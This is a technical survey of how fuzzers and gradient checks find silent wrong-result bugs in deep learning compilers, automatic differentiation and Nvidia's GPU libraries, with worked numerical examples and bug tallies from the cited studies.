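*NNSmith* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical fuzzer for deep learning compilers. The fuzzer first has to build a valid model, because a compiler rejects an invalid one before optimising anything. Matrix multiplication, for instance, accepts only matrices whose dimensions match. NNSmith therefore has written rules for each operator, and a constraint solver checks every new operator against the model so far. The solver tends to make every dimension as small as possible, usually 1, so NNSmith forces it to pick sizes from random ranges. The sizes matter because one TVM bug appeared with a tensor of shape 1 × 1 × 48 but not with one of shape 1 × 1 × 1.

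When weights and inputs were chosen at random, 56.8% of NNSmith's 20-operator models produced an infinity or a NaN in at least one operator. Two correct implementations may treat these values differently, so a disagreement is weak evidence of a bug. An infinity can also hide a bug. If the last operator raises its input to a huge power, the right and wrong values may both overflow. NNSmith uses gradient descent to search for weights and inputs that avoid infinities and NaNs in every operator. For 10-operator models, this took 3.5 milliseconds on average and succeeded 98% of the time.

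NNSmith exports a model from PyTorch to ONNX, compiles it, and compares the compiled model's output with PyTorch's. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, it compiles the model again with optimisation switched off. If the optimised and unoptimised outputs differ, an optimisation is at fault. If they agree with each other but not with PyTorch, the error may lie in the compiler's import step or in PyTorch's exporter.

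One bug can cause hundreds of failures, so the researchers have to reduce and sort them. This is harder for wrong results than for crashes, which come with error messages. Shen and colleagues, who developed a fuzzer called OATest for compiler optimisations, look for the smallest set of optimisations that still produces the wrong result. They count wrong results with the same smallest set as one bug, which could merge separate mistakes in the same optimisation. The researchers then report each case, and the developers decide whether it is a bug.

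### Crashes and wrong results in the fuzzers' tallies

CRADLE, one of the first tools of this kind, ran existing models on different deep learning libraries and compared the outputs. Its successor LEMON altered existing models, but only with operators that keep a tensor's shape, which rules out most uses of convolution. NNSmith removed that restriction by building models from scratch. Later fuzzers differ mainly in where they get their knowledge of the software:

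- **NeuRI** (2023) infers the rules for combining operators instead of relying on handwritten ones.
- **WhiteFox** (2024) has a language model read the compiler's source code, work out what triggers each optimisation, and write tests to match.
- **DeepConstr** (2024) uses a language model to extract more complete rules for valid tests.
- **Opera** (2024) collects tests for deep learning libraries and turns each use of an operator into a one-operator model for a compiler.

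OATest inserts patterns from the compiler's own tests into random models. In Shen and colleagues' comparison, the compiler rejected more than half of WhiteFox's tests as invalid before optimising them.

Papers on fuzzers usually lead with the total number of bugs, most of which are crashes.

| Fuzzer | Software tested | Bugs | Crashes | Wrong results | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSmith | TVM, ONNX Runtime, TensorRT, PyTorch's exporter | 72 | 55 | 17 | 24% |
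| Opera | TVM, TensorRT, OpenVINO | 170 | 101 | 69 | 41% |
| OATest | TVM, ONNX Runtime | 42 (confirmed only) | 36 | 6 | 14% |

ONNX Runtime is Microsoft's library for running ONNX models, and TensorRT is Nvidia's closed-source compiler. The three shares mostly reflect what each fuzzer tests. Opera concentrates on the stage where a compiler translates each of a framework's operators into the compiler's own notation, and a translation can easily be valid but wrong. *A Tale of Two DL Cities* (Shen, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes how TVM translated PyTorch's Threshold operator as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Threshold takes two settings, a cut-off and a replacement value. With a cut-off of 2 and a replacement of 1, the inputs −1, 1.5 and 3 should become 1, 1 and 3, but ReLU gives 0, 1.5 and 3. The two operators agree only if both settings are zero.

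One of NNSmith's finds is harder to hit. TVM simplified an integer expression of the form

(⌊(x mod y) / i⌋ × i) mod z

to (x mod y) mod z, as if dividing by i, rounding down and multiplying by i again changed nothing. With x = 7, y = 10, i = 2 and z = 5, the correct result is 6 mod 5 = 1, whereas the simplified formula gives 7 mod 5 = 2. With x = 6, both give 1.

Developers had confirmed or fixed 59 of Opera's 101 crashes but only 31 of its 69 wrong results. This may be because some of the reported wrong results weren't bugs, or because developers take longer to judge them. If only confirmed or fixed bugs count, the share that are wrong results falls to 34%.

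### The benchmark of 77 wrong-result bugs

The number of bugs a fuzzer finds doesn't show how many it missed, so Li and colleagues turned their collection of 116 torch.compile bugs into a benchmark. They kept 77, dropping bugs that had no code to reproduce them, had no identifiable patch or needed special hardware, along with a few others. They then ran the fuzzers NNSmith, NeuRI, Opera, WhiteFox and DeepConstr on PyTorch 2.0 to 2.7 and collected every test in which the compiled model gave a wrong result.

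Such a test can reveal an error but not which bug caused it. Li and colleagues therefore ran each test on the versions of torch.compile from just before and just after the developers patched a given bug. If the test failed on the first version and passed on the second, the fuzzer had found that bug. The researchers also checked each detection by hand.

The five fuzzers together found 26 of the 77 bugs, or 33.8%. NeuRI and WhiteFox found the most, with 12 each (15.6%), followed by DeepConstr with 6 and Opera and NNSmith with 4 each. These counts add up to 38 because more than one fuzzer found some of the bugs, but every fuzzer also found at least one that the others missed.

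| Type of bug | In the benchmark | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Operator | 33 | 17 | 16 |
| Memory | 22 | 6 | 16 |
| Other | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 77 | 26 | 51 |

(The paper once gives the number of operator bugs found as 16, but its own breakdown into nine and eight adds up to 17.)

None of the fuzzers found any of the 15 graph bugs, in which torch.compile captures the program wrongly or reuses an outdated graph. Eleven of these bugs are triggered by ordinary Python features or by changes to the program's environment, such as a setting that replaces one operator with another. The fuzzers rarely generate either, since they build models almost entirely from mathematical operators. Detecting the other four requires a different kind of check. For one of them, a tester would have to run the compiled model several times with different inputs and notice that the outputs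 were suspiciously alike, whereas the fuzzers compare only a single run.

Of the 16 operator bugs that the fuzzers missed, 13 involve a single operator that at least one fuzzer tested, but not with the boundary setting or extreme value that triggers the bug. Precautions against false alarms may be partly responsible, because a fuzzer that keeps its inputs moderate to avoid infinities will seldom try a number like 10²⁰, where a naive formula for acosh fails. The other three missed bugs need a particular sequence of operators. WhiteFox was the only fuzzer to find other bugs of this kind, three in all, which suggests that reading the compiler's source code helps.

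The fuzzers missed memory bugs for a similar reason. They covered nearly all the in-place operations involved, but didn't apply them to aliases created in unusual ways, such as with unfold or by indexing nested lists. So the list of operators a fuzzer supports is a poor guide to the bugs it can find.

The 33.8% detection rate describes 77 bugs that were already known and fixed, not silent bugs in general. Some may have been reported because a fuzzer found them, which would inflate the rate. On the other hand, Li and colleagues used default settings, and for WhiteFox they reused tests that its developers had published. Longer runs might have found more bugs, though probably not many graph bugs, because the fuzzers seldom generate the code that triggers them.

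### AlignGuard's 23 new bugs

Li and colleagues then built a tool, AlignGuard, to see whether knowledge of past bugs would help find new ones. For each bug in their collection, a language model reads the report and the fix, describes what triggered the bug, and writes rules that pair a condition with an action, such as "if a model contains an alias of a tensor, insert an in-place change to it." A smaller language model then applies the rules to existing tests. Li and colleagues started with 341 tests from PyTorch's main test file for the compiler, none of which revealed a wrong-result bug before the changes.

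AlignGuard found 23 wrong-result bugs that were new to PyTorch's developers. The developers confirmed all 23, had fixed 10 by the time of the paper, and marked 14 as high priority. Twelve are memory bugs, seven are operator bugs, three are graph bugs and one is a precision bug.

One of the memory bugs is easy to follow with a single row of the paper's example. The model doubles x = [0, 1] to get [0, 2] and joins it with y = [0, 1] to form a new tensor, [0, 2, 0, 1]. It swaps the first two entries of the new tensor and adds them to the doubled x:

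[2, 0] + [0, 2] = [2, 2]

The compiled model returned [4, 0], which is the result if the swap also changes x, since [2, 0] + [2, 0] = [4, 0]. Joining tensors makes a copy, so x should have stayed the same. The output looks as if the compiler treated that copy as sharing storage with x. This is the opposite of the unfold bug in Li and colleagues' collection, where the compiler failed to account for storage that two tensors shared.

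All three graph bugs involved random numbers. In one, the compiled model used a different random number generator from eager execution. This happened only if the input had an unusual memory layout and more than 16 elements, so a test with a smaller tensor would have passed.

These results are strong evidence that recent versions of PyTorch contained serious silent bugs that the official tests didn't catch, and that small changes to those tests were enough to expose them. They provide much less evidence about unfamiliar kinds of bug, because every rule came from a known bug.

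### Reprise and the softmax sum

Fuzzers also spend much of their time on bugs they have already found. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing*, published in October 2026, reports that NeuRI produced 276 crash reports in 10,000 models for ONNX Runtime, all from two bugs. The paper also presents Reprise, a fuzzer that tries to avoid such repeats. After each confirmed bug, a researcher writes a short description of the operators, sizes and values that trigger it, and Reprise stops building models that match. On PyTorch, this cut crash reports from 594 to 37. The measurement covered only crashes, because wrong results are hard to group by cause.

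*Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* reports 25 new bugs, 24 of them from a single month of testing:

| Compiler | Crashes | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| TVM | 8 | 0 |
| PyTorch | 5 | 6 |
| ONNX Runtime | 2 | 4 |
| All | 15 | 10 |

Of the ten wrong-result bugs, or miscompilations, developers have fixed two and confirmed five. They declined to act on one and have not yet responded to the other two.

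One of the five confirmed bugs is the softmax example described earlier, in which torch.compile replaces a sum of probabilities with exactly 1 before rounding it down. Take twelve equal inputs. Softmax gives each a probability of 1/12, which float32 stores as about 0.083333336. The total then depends on how the program adds them:

| Method | Total | Rounded down |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.99999988 | 0 |
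| Three groups of four, then the three subtotals | 1 | 1 |
| Compiled model, without adding | 1 | 1 |

The compiled output is correct by exact arithmetic, but most fuzzers for torch.compile treat eager execution as correct by definition. Eager execution can return either 0 or 1 here, because PyTorch doesn't guarantee the order in which it adds numbers. Rounding error determines the model's yes-or-no output in this case, so fixing the compiler wouldn't make that output reliable.

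The difference is still worth recording, because someone who tests a model in eager execution and then deploys the compiled version may get behaviour that the tests never showed. The constant can also hide a NaN, but a fuzzer that avoids NaNs will never test that case.

Liu and colleagues found nearly the same pattern with NNSmith, but they called it a false alarm and filtered out such cases. Their model applied a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, to a large input and then rounded down. The sigmoid gave a value just below 1 in the reference and exactly 1 in the optimised model, so the rounded results were 0 and 1. In a comparison of the two fuzzers' bug counts, similar behaviour would therefore count as a bug for Reprise but not for NNSmith.

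Other cases have a clear answer. One ONNX Runtime bug returned −0.0 as the absolute value of +0.0, which violates the international standard for floating-point arithmetic. The two zeros compare as equal, so the error shows only if a later operator depends on the sign. For example, dividing 1 by −0.0 gives minus infinity instead of plus infinity. The developers have fixed this bug.

### False alarms and the choice of tolerance

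Opera and OATest both report a possible bug if any output differs from the reference by more than 0.001. Shen and colleagues justify this limit by the rounding errors that build up over many layers, and TVM's own tests also use it. But a fixed limit is too loose for small outputs and too tight for large ones. A classifier with 10,000 classes gives each class an average probability of 0.0001, so a bug could make a probability of that size five times too large and still pass. Near 100,000, neighbouring float32 numbers are about 0.008 apart, so the tools would report even the smallest possible rounding difference.

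Reprise reports a difference only if the relative error is above 1% and the absolute error is above 0.001. This prevents the false alarms for large numbers, but an output of 504 instead of 500 passes. The limit is also loose for Opera, whose models have only one operator and so accumulate little rounding error.

A fuzzer can make a small error easier to detect by amplifying it. In one of Reprise's PyTorch bugs, the compiled model computes a sum less accurately when the sum is close to zero. The error is tiny until a later operator takes the reciprocal. If the sum should be 0.000001 and the compiled model gets 0.000002, the reciprocal is 500,000 instead of 1,000,000. PyTorch's developers fixed this bug, so they evidently didn't regard it as ordinary rounding. But amplification also magnifies harmless rounding errors, as the softmax and sigmoid examples show.

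Some false alarms cannot be prevented by changing the tolerance. Opera produced nine false alarms, all from comparing outputs. Four came from operators that draw random numbers, and three came from operations whose result is undefined, such as certain remainders. In the other two, the bug was in Keras, the reference, rather than in the compiler.

### Bugs that both implementations share

Opera exposed the two Keras bugs only because the compiler didn't have the same errors. If both implementations contain the same error, their outputs agree and the test passes. This is especially likely when comparing eager and compiled execution, because both start from the same framework code. TensorFlow's mean pairwise squared error, for instance, was defined incorrectly, so a compiler that translated the definition correctly would return the same wrong number.

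Comparing separate libraries, as CRADLE did, gives a better chance of finding such errors, unless one library's developers copied the formula from the other. When the results differ, testers again have to decide which library is wrong, and the libraries may define an operator slightly differently on purpose. Even with fully independent libraries, a test can find errors only in what it compares. NNSmith and Opera compare the outputs of finished models, so they would miss a wrong gradient, which affects only training.

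## Experiments on gradients and automatic differentiation

A test can find wrong gradients only if it runs the backward pass, which most fuzzers skip. Checking predictions can't expose the error because prediction uses only the forward pass, and the loss curve is also an unreliable sign of it.

Suppose a model predicts wx + c, and the training data are x = 1, 2, 3 with targets 3, 5, 7. The correct values are w = 2 and c = 1. Both start at zero, but a bug always sets the gradient for c to zero, so training adjusts only w, which settles at 34/14 ≈ 2.43. The mean squared error falls from 27.7 to 0.14. A correct run would reach zero, but nobody would expect zero error on noisy real data, so the faulty run would look like a success.

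A gradient with the wrong sign can also go unnoticed. *Automatic Differentiation from Scratch* (2026) describes a user mistake in which leaving out one PyTorch setting changed a weight's gradient from −0.56 to +0.06. PyTorch gave no warning, and according to the paper, the loss may still fall in such a case.

### Reverse mode and forward mode

Automatic differentiation breaks a computation into elementary steps and combines their derivatives with the chain rule. It can do this in two directions. Yang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Fuzzing Automatic Differentiation in Deep-Learning Libraries*, illustrate both with the function

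f = ln(x₁x₂) + sin(x₁)

at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2:

| Step | Value | Forward mode: derivative of this step with respect to x₁ | Reverse mode: derivative of f with respect to this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1.54 |
| x₂ | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| v₁ = x₁x₂ | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| v₂ = ln(v₁) | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| v₃ = sin(x₁) | 0.84 | 0.54 | 1 |
| f = v₂ + v₃ | 1.53 | 1.54 | 1 |

Forward mode computes derivatives down the table, alongside the ordinary computation. Reverse mode first computes and stores all the values, then computes derivatives from the bottom row up. x₁ affects f through both the product and the sine, so reverse mode adds their contributions, 0.5 × 2 = 1 and 0.54, to get 1.54.

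One forward-mode pass gives the derivatives with respect to a single input, while one reverse-mode pass gives the derivatives of a single output with respect to every input. A language model has billions of weights but only one loss, so training uses reverse mode. Forward mode is still useful to testers because it should produce the same derivatives by a different method.

### The central-difference check

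A test can also estimate a derivative without using any derivative rules. It moves the input x a small distance h in each direction and measures how the output changes:

(f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / (2h)

This central difference has two sources of error. *GradRepair-ODE* (2026), a paper on repairing gradients in models based on differential equations, gives the error from the step size as proportional to h² and the error from rounding as proportional to u/h, where u is the size of a rounding error. For f(x) = x³ at x = 1, the correct derivative is 3 and the central difference is exactly 3 + h² before rounding. The approximate errors are:

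| h | From step size | From rounding in float32 | From rounding in float64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0000006 | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.00006 | 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.00001 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.006 | 10⁻¹¹ |

A smaller step therefore helps only up to a point. In float32, the best step here is about 0.003, which gives a total error of about 0.00003. Testers prefer the 64-bit format float64 because it allows a much more accurate check.

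Broadcasting is a good example of what the check can find. When an operation combines tensors of different shapes, the framework stretches the smaller one to fit. Take a = (1, 2, 3) and a single number b. The program multiplies each element of a by b and adds up the results:

f(b) = 1b + 2b + 3b = 6b

The gradient for b is 6. To compute it, the backward rule finds the gradient for each of the three stretched copies of b, which are 1, 2 and 3, and adds them. Suppose a faulty rule forgets to add them and keeps only the first. It returns 1, which has the right shape and the right sign. With b = 2 and h = 0.01, the central difference gives

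(12.06 − 11.94) / 0.02 = 6

so the check exposes the bug. Without it, plain gradient descent would update b at a sixth of the intended rate. With a = (1, 2, −6), the correct gradient would be −3 and the faulty rule would still return 1, so b would move the wrong way. *MiniTensor* (2026), which describes a small tensor library, recommends finite differences as a reference for broadcasting for this sort of reason, even though they are slow.

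### ∇Fuzz and its 173 bugs

Yang and colleagues built ∇Fuzz, which they describe as the first fuzzer aimed specifically at automatic differentiation. It takes inputs from an existing fuzzer, FreeFuzz, and tests one library function at a time:

1. It calls the function ten times in the ordinary way. If the outputs differ, the function is random and the test stops.
2. It calls the function again with reverse mode and with forward mode switched on, and checks that the output stays the same.
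3. If so, it compares the gradients from reverse mode, forward mode and central differences.
4. If those agree too, it treats the gradient as a new function and repeats the procedure, which tests second derivatives.

The central difference is necessary because both modes can make the same error. PyTorch's hardshrink function returns its input when the input's absolute value is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0, it always returns its input, so the derivative is 1 everywhere. At an input of 0, however, both modes returned a derivative of 0, and only the central difference gave the correct value of 1.

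In other cases the modes disagreed. PyTorch's trace function adds up the diagonal of a matrix. A matrix with four rows and two columns has two diagonal elements, but reverse mode gave three elements a gradient of 1. In training, that would change an element that has no effect on the result. PyTorch's rrelu function passes positive inputs through unchanged, but reverse mode returned gradients of 0 for two positive inputs in the test, which would stop any earlier layer from learning through them. PyTorch's developers fixed the rrelu bug immediately.

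Step 2 revealed a different kind of bug, in which asking for a gradient changed the output. A JAX function that looks up an element by position was given the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the position −7. It returned 1 when called normally and 4 in reverse mode. Yang and colleagues traced the error to reverse mode converting the negative position more than once. A normal call adds the list's length, 5, to get −2, which is still out of range and apparently becomes the first position. Reverse mode adds 5 again to get 3, and the element at position 3, counting from zero, is 4.

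The study tested PyTorch 1.11, TensorFlow 2.9, JAX 0.3.14 and OneFlow 0.7.0, a framework designed for training on many devices.

| Library | Functions tested | Bugs found | Confirmed | Confirmed bugs found by comparing gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 1,071 of 1,592 | 80 | 77 | 46 |
| TensorFlow | 1,902 of 6,381 | 29 | 23 | 19 |
| JAX | 634 of 791 | 34 | 23 | 9 |
| OneFlow | 299 of 409 | 30 | 21 | 5 |
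| All | | 173 | 144 | 79 |

Of the 144 confirmed bugs, 117 were new to the developers and 107 were in automatic differentiation. The 79 in the last column is the closest figure to a count of wrong gradients. It isn't exact, because the study doesn't count crashes separately, and the 79 may include some of the four confirmed bugs in the libraries' own numerical gradient checkers. ∇Fuzz could also have missed some wrong gradients, because it skips the gradient comparison for a function once it finds an inconsistent output.

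Neither FreeFuzz nor Muffin, an earlier fuzzer that runs whole training steps, could detect any of the 107 bugs. Six of the 11 high-priority automatic differentiation issues reported to PyTorch in May and June 2022 came from ∇Fuzz. Functions that thousands of people could call evidently contained serious gradient bugs, many of which the tests and users of the time had missed. However, the versions tested all predate torch.compile, so the counts are weak evidence of how many bugs remain in current releases.

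### Points where the derivative does not exist

ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a slope of 0 on the left of zero and 1 on the right. At zero itself it has no derivative. The central difference there is

(h − 0) / (2h) = 0.5

whereas a framework normally returns 0. Neither is a mistake, but a naive test would report a bug. The same happens with the absolute value, for which JAX returned 1 at zero and the central difference was 0.

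To avoid such false alarms, ∇Fuzz picks five random points within 0.0001 of the input and compares their outputs and numerical gradients with those at the input. If any differ, it treats the function as non-differentiable at the input and drops the case. It uses numerical gradients because a bug in automatic differentiation could otherwise make a smooth function look as if it had a corner. This filter and a second one, for changes in precision, together cut the share of false alarms among reported gradient bugs from 66.7% to 22.4%.

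Yang and colleagues checked the excluded cases by hand and found no real bugs among them. When they widened the distance to 0.001, the filter removed two real PyTorch bugs. The filter would also hide a bug that occurs only at a corner. For example, ∇Fuzz would not report a rule that returned 7 as the gradient of ReLU at zero, where only values from 0 to 1 are reasonable. Inputs of exactly zero are common, for instance in the padding around an image.

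Automatic differentiation can compute a wrong gradient where a function has a corner, as ReLU does at zero, even when the derivative rule for each operation is acceptable by itself. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always equals x, so its derivative is 1. If the framework uses 0 for the slope of ReLU at zero, both terms contribute 0 to the gradient at x = 0, so the computed gradient is 0. *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (2023) calls the weights where this happens the "incorrect set" and the weights where no correct gradient exists the "non-differentiable set".

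Both sets make up a negligible share of all real numbers, but so does the finite selection of real numbers that a computer can represent, in the same mathematical sense. The sets' negligible share therefore doesn't rule out trouble at the weights a computer actually uses. ∇Fuzz's filter would keep the ReLU example because the function is smooth, and ∇Fuzz would report it as a possible bug. Someone would then have to decide whether it is a defect or a known limit of the method.

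### Compiled models and custom gradient functions

Studies of torch.compile mostly focus on model outputs. The 116 bugs that Li and colleagues collected all involve incorrect outputs from compiled models, so a bug that affected only gradients might not have qualified. FlashFuzz, a more recent fuzzer for framework functions, has the same gap. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (2025) reports that the fuzzer looks for differences in outputs and error messages between CPU and GPU.

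Rondo, the tool in *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers*, does compare gradients. It runs the same sequence of calls in three ways: without compilation, with fresh compilation before every call, and with compiled code kept from one call to the next. PyTorch issue 162174, one of the reports that guided its design, shows why comparing outputs alone can miss a bug. The user called a compiled model with gradients for its weights turned off, then turned them on and called it again. The second output was correct, but PyTorch reused the code compiled for the first call and produced no gradients for the weights, although every one should have been 1. Developers make this kind of change when they freeze part of a model and later train it.

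Rondo found 117 bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and Huawei's framework, MindSpore. They include incorrect gradients, but the paper doesn't give a separate count. In one case, PyTorch's weight normalisation returned wrong outputs along with infinite or NaN gradients. Developers confirmed 35 of the 39 reports they received, which supports the tool's accuracy, but the researchers didn't submit most of the 117 bugs to developers.

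Users can also write their own gradient rules. In PyTorch, a custom autograd function contains separate code for the forward and backward computations, and PyTorch does not ensure that the two match. If the forward code computes x³ and the backward code uses 2x² instead of 3x², the gradient at x = 1 is 2 instead of 3. A central difference would reveal the mismatch. Even a correct custom function can go wrong under torch.compile. Li and colleagues identified missing support for tracing such functions as one cause.

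Some combinations fail safely. *Is your uncertainty map wrong, or is its target?* (2026) reports that PyTorch's activation checkpointing, which saves memory by recomputing values, uses a custom function that doesn't support forward mode. Trying to use forward mode raises an error, so the user at least knows the gradient is missing.

A handwritten gradient rule is sometimes safer than automatic differentiation. *GRADSOLVE* (2026), which computes gradients for large sets of differential equations on GPUs, uses a kernel that overwrites values after reading them. Reverse mode may still need those values, and the automatic differentiation in Warp, Nvidia's library for GPU kernels, doesn't handle such overwrites correctly. *GRADSOLVE* therefore uses a handwritten backward rule and checks the gradients against central differences.

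### Low precision, large tensors, second derivatives and combined operators

Central differences work badly with the 16-bit numbers used in much of modern training. Suppose a function adds up its inputs and stores the total in float16. If the total is near 16, where neighbouring float16 numbers are about 0.01 apart, moving an input by 0.0001 doesn't change the stored total, and the central difference is 0 instead of the correct derivative, 1. Yang and colleagues therefore used central differences only at high precision and excluded functions whose inputs and outputs have different precisions. The check could miss a wrong gradient rule in code that runs only at low precision.

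Comparing reverse and forward mode doesn't settle such cases either. In bfloat16, JAX computed the gradient of sin(πx)/(πx) at x = −0.125 as 0.344 in reverse mode and 0.375 in forward mode. The true value is about 0.405, so the results were 15% and 7% too low. JAX's developers rejected the report because they accept the loss of accuracy in exchange for speed. A real bug that made a gradient 15% too small could look much the same.

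For large tensors, the main obstacle is the amount of computation. Central differences need two runs of the function for each input, or two billion runs for a model with a billion weights. A faster method needs only two runs. It moves all the weights at once in a random direction and compares the change in the loss with the change predicted from the gradient. *GradRepair-ODE* treats the result as evidence rather than proof that the gradient is correct. In a step of length 1 spread over a million weights, each weight moves by about 0.001, so an error of 1 in a single weight's gradient changes the comparison by only about 0.001.

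Tests on small tensors can miss bugs that appear only at large sizes. A 32-bit index covers 4,294,967,296 positions and then wraps around to zero, so a kernel that needs a later position reads an earlier one instead. *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range* (2026) tested large matrix multiplications on Apple GPUs with PyTorch 2.14.0. Of 604 runs with a backward pass, 420 were correct, 144 stopped with an error and 40 gave wrong results without an error. In 20 of those 40, at batch sizes of 65,537 and 65,538, the output was correct but both gradients were wrong. The sizes were chosen to probe the limit, so 40 in 604 is not an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use.

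Second derivatives matter for methods that train on a gradient, such as neural networks that learn to satisfy a physical equation. A differentiation rule can pass the first-order check and fail the second-order one. JAX's power function, aᵇ, had correct first derivatives at a = 2 and b = 0. Differentiating with respect to both variables should give 0.5 in either order, but reverse mode gave 2 for one of the orders. ∇Fuzz found eight confirmed bugs through second derivatives, compared with 71 through first derivatives. A first-order bug stops the test before it reaches the second order, so the lower count doesn't mean that second derivatives are more reliable.

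∇Fuzz also tests functions individually, whereas some gradient errors arise only when functions are combined. For example, code might return √x if x is above 1 and x otherwise. The correct derivative at x = 0 is 1, but JAX differentiates both branches, multiplies the unused branch's derivative by zero, and gets 0 × ∞, which is NaN. *Systematic LLM Translation of Legacy Scientific Code to Differentiable Frameworks* (2026) attributes 17 of 48 bugs in a translated land surface model to this pattern. Another nine gave zero or wrong gradients, for instance because an ordinary Python conversion cut a value off from JAX's record of the computation. These faults were in the translated code, not in JAX, but they were hard to find. The team confirmed non-zero gradients for all seven parameters only 27 days after first trying to compute a gradient with JAX.

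Operators can also interfere with one another through shared storage. *TensorBound* (Li, Sha and Chen, 2026), a study of how compilers and runtime software lose track of tensors, describes a case in which PyTorch updated part of a tensor in place without checking whether another input to the operation shared its storage. The example isn't specifically about gradients, but a similar update in a backward pass could corrupt a gradient, and a test that gave every input its own storage would miss the bug.

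## Evidence on GPU kernels and closed-source vendor libraries

On Nvidia GPUs, frameworks pass much of their heaviest arithmetic to Nvidia's libraries. cuBLAS multiplies matrices, and cuDNN provides convolution, normalisation, pooling and attention. TensorRT compiles a trained model into a program for one type of GPU. Nvidia distributes the core of all three only as compiled code, with no public change history and no complete list of bugs, so researchers can't count fixes or read the faulty lines the way they did for PyTorch and TVM.

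### How a framework chooses an algorithm

A convolution can run in many ways, and the fastest depends on the tensor shapes, the number format and the GPU. cuDNN calls each implementation an engine. The choice usually works like this:

1. The framework describes the operation and its tensors to cuDNN.
2. cuDNN ranks the suitable engines with heuristics, rules that predict which will be fastest. Nvidia's sample code for a matrix multiplication asks for a set of heuristics called mode A.
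3. The framework takes the first engine that works, or times several and keeps the fastest. PyTorch does the timing if the user turns on its benchmark setting.

cuBLAS also uses heuristics. TensorRT mostly times its candidates in advance, while it builds the program.

The choice of engine can change the result. According to Nvidia's *Release Notes* for cuDNN, engine 3 computes remainders differently from the other engines when a graph contains only element-by-element operations. For −7 divided by 3, it gives a remainder of 2 and the others give −1. It also converts 2.7 to the integer 2, whereas the rest of cuDNN rounds to 3. Nvidia has listed both differences as known issues in every version from 9.22.0 to 9.28.1. Most users never see which engine ran, so they can't easily tell whether a warning about engine 3 applies to them.

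### Wrong results in cuDNN's release notes

The notes for versions 9.17.1 to 9.28.1 list at least 13 fixes for incorrect outputs or gradients. The table shows five of them and one bug that is still open.

| Operation | When the result could be wrong | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Depthwise convolution, which filters each channel separately | Convolutions of different sizes, such as 112 × 112 and 14 × 14, run one after the other | Fixed in 9.24.0 |
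| Attention for one new token | The stored text doesn't fill the last block, and the scores are negative | Fixed in 9.24.1 |
| Gradients of normalisation | Several backward passes with few rows and explicit tuning | Known in 9.22.0, fixed in 9.23.0 |
| Matrix multiplication through cuBLASLt, a part of cuBLAS | Certain cases with 32-bit inputs and 16-bit outputs | Fixed in 9.21.0 |
| Attention with 8-bit numbers | Embedding dimension below 64 on Blackwell GPUs | Fixed in 9.19.1 |
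| Fused matrix multiplication with engine 11 | The two inputs have different batch sizes and one needs stretching | Listed since 9.24.0, open in 9.28.1 |

For the normalisation bug, users could set CUDNN_ENABLE_DEFAULT_KERNEL_CACHE to 0, which stops cuDNN from reusing compiled kernels by default. This wouldn't have helped programs that created their own caches, because the bug affected those too. Any test that ran each convolution in a fresh process would have missed the convolution bug.

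Nvidia explains the attention bug in enough detail to reconstruct roughly what happened. cuDNN processes the stored tokens in blocks. With a block size of 128 and 300 stored tokens, the last block contains 44 real columns and 84 beyond the end of the text. Softmax subtracts the largest score from every score before taking exponentials. If there are two real scores, −200 and −201, the exponentials should be e⁰ = 1 and e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, which give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. But if a column beyond the end contributes a score of 0, the largest score becomes 0. Both e⁻²⁰⁰ and e⁻²⁰¹ are too small for float32, so both real tokens get a probability of zero.

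Only four of the 13 bugs had appeared as known issues in the notes for an earlier version. At least eight first appeared as fixes, so users had no warning from the notes while they were running the faulty code. Most entries also omit the first affected version, so readers cannot calculate from the notes how long those bugs were latent.

### Other evidence about closed libraries

Bugs in a vendor library are sometimes documented in the notes for software that depends on it. In the notes for its TransformerEngine library, Nvidia attributes NaNs in attention without a causal mask to cuDNN 9.13 and 9.14, and gives setting NVTE_FUSED_ATTN to 0 as the workaround. In the *Release Notes* for cuDNN 9.9.0, Nvidia warns of incorrect matrix products when several GPUs share one execution plan and use cuBLASLt from CUDA Toolkit 12.9, and recommends the 12.8 version of cuBLASLt instead. A user may therefore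 need to read the notes for several products to find a bug in one of them.

Outsiders can also test a closed library by comparing its outputs with a reference, as Liu and colleagues did when they tested TensorRT with NNSmith. Such a test can prove an output wrong, but only for the engine that ran. On another GPU or with another shape, the heuristics may select an engine that the test did not run.

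Chosen inputs can reveal how a closed-source kernel does its arithmetic. Tensor cores, the GPU units that multiply small matrices, often take 16-bit inputs, but the running total may have 16 or 32 bits. To find out which, a tester can multiply a row of 4,096 ones by a column of 4,096 ones. Above 2,048, float16 can represent only every second whole number. A kernel that adds the products one at a time in float16 reaches 2,048 and stays there, because 2,049 rounds back down. A result of 4,096 means that the kernel used a wider total or added the products in groups. A tester can detect the loss of precision this way but can't tell whether the vendor considers it a bug.

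### Studies of open kernels

Many newer kernels are open source, especially those for language models. *An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems* (Gao, Bi and colleagues, 2026) examined 300 closed issues from seven open libraries, including FlashAttention (attention kernels) and CUTLASS (Nvidia's matrix routines). In 53 cases (17.7%), an operation finished but returned wrong outputs or gradients. More than half of the issues were failures to install, load or build the software. Excluding those, 53 of 145 issues (36.6%) involved wrong results.

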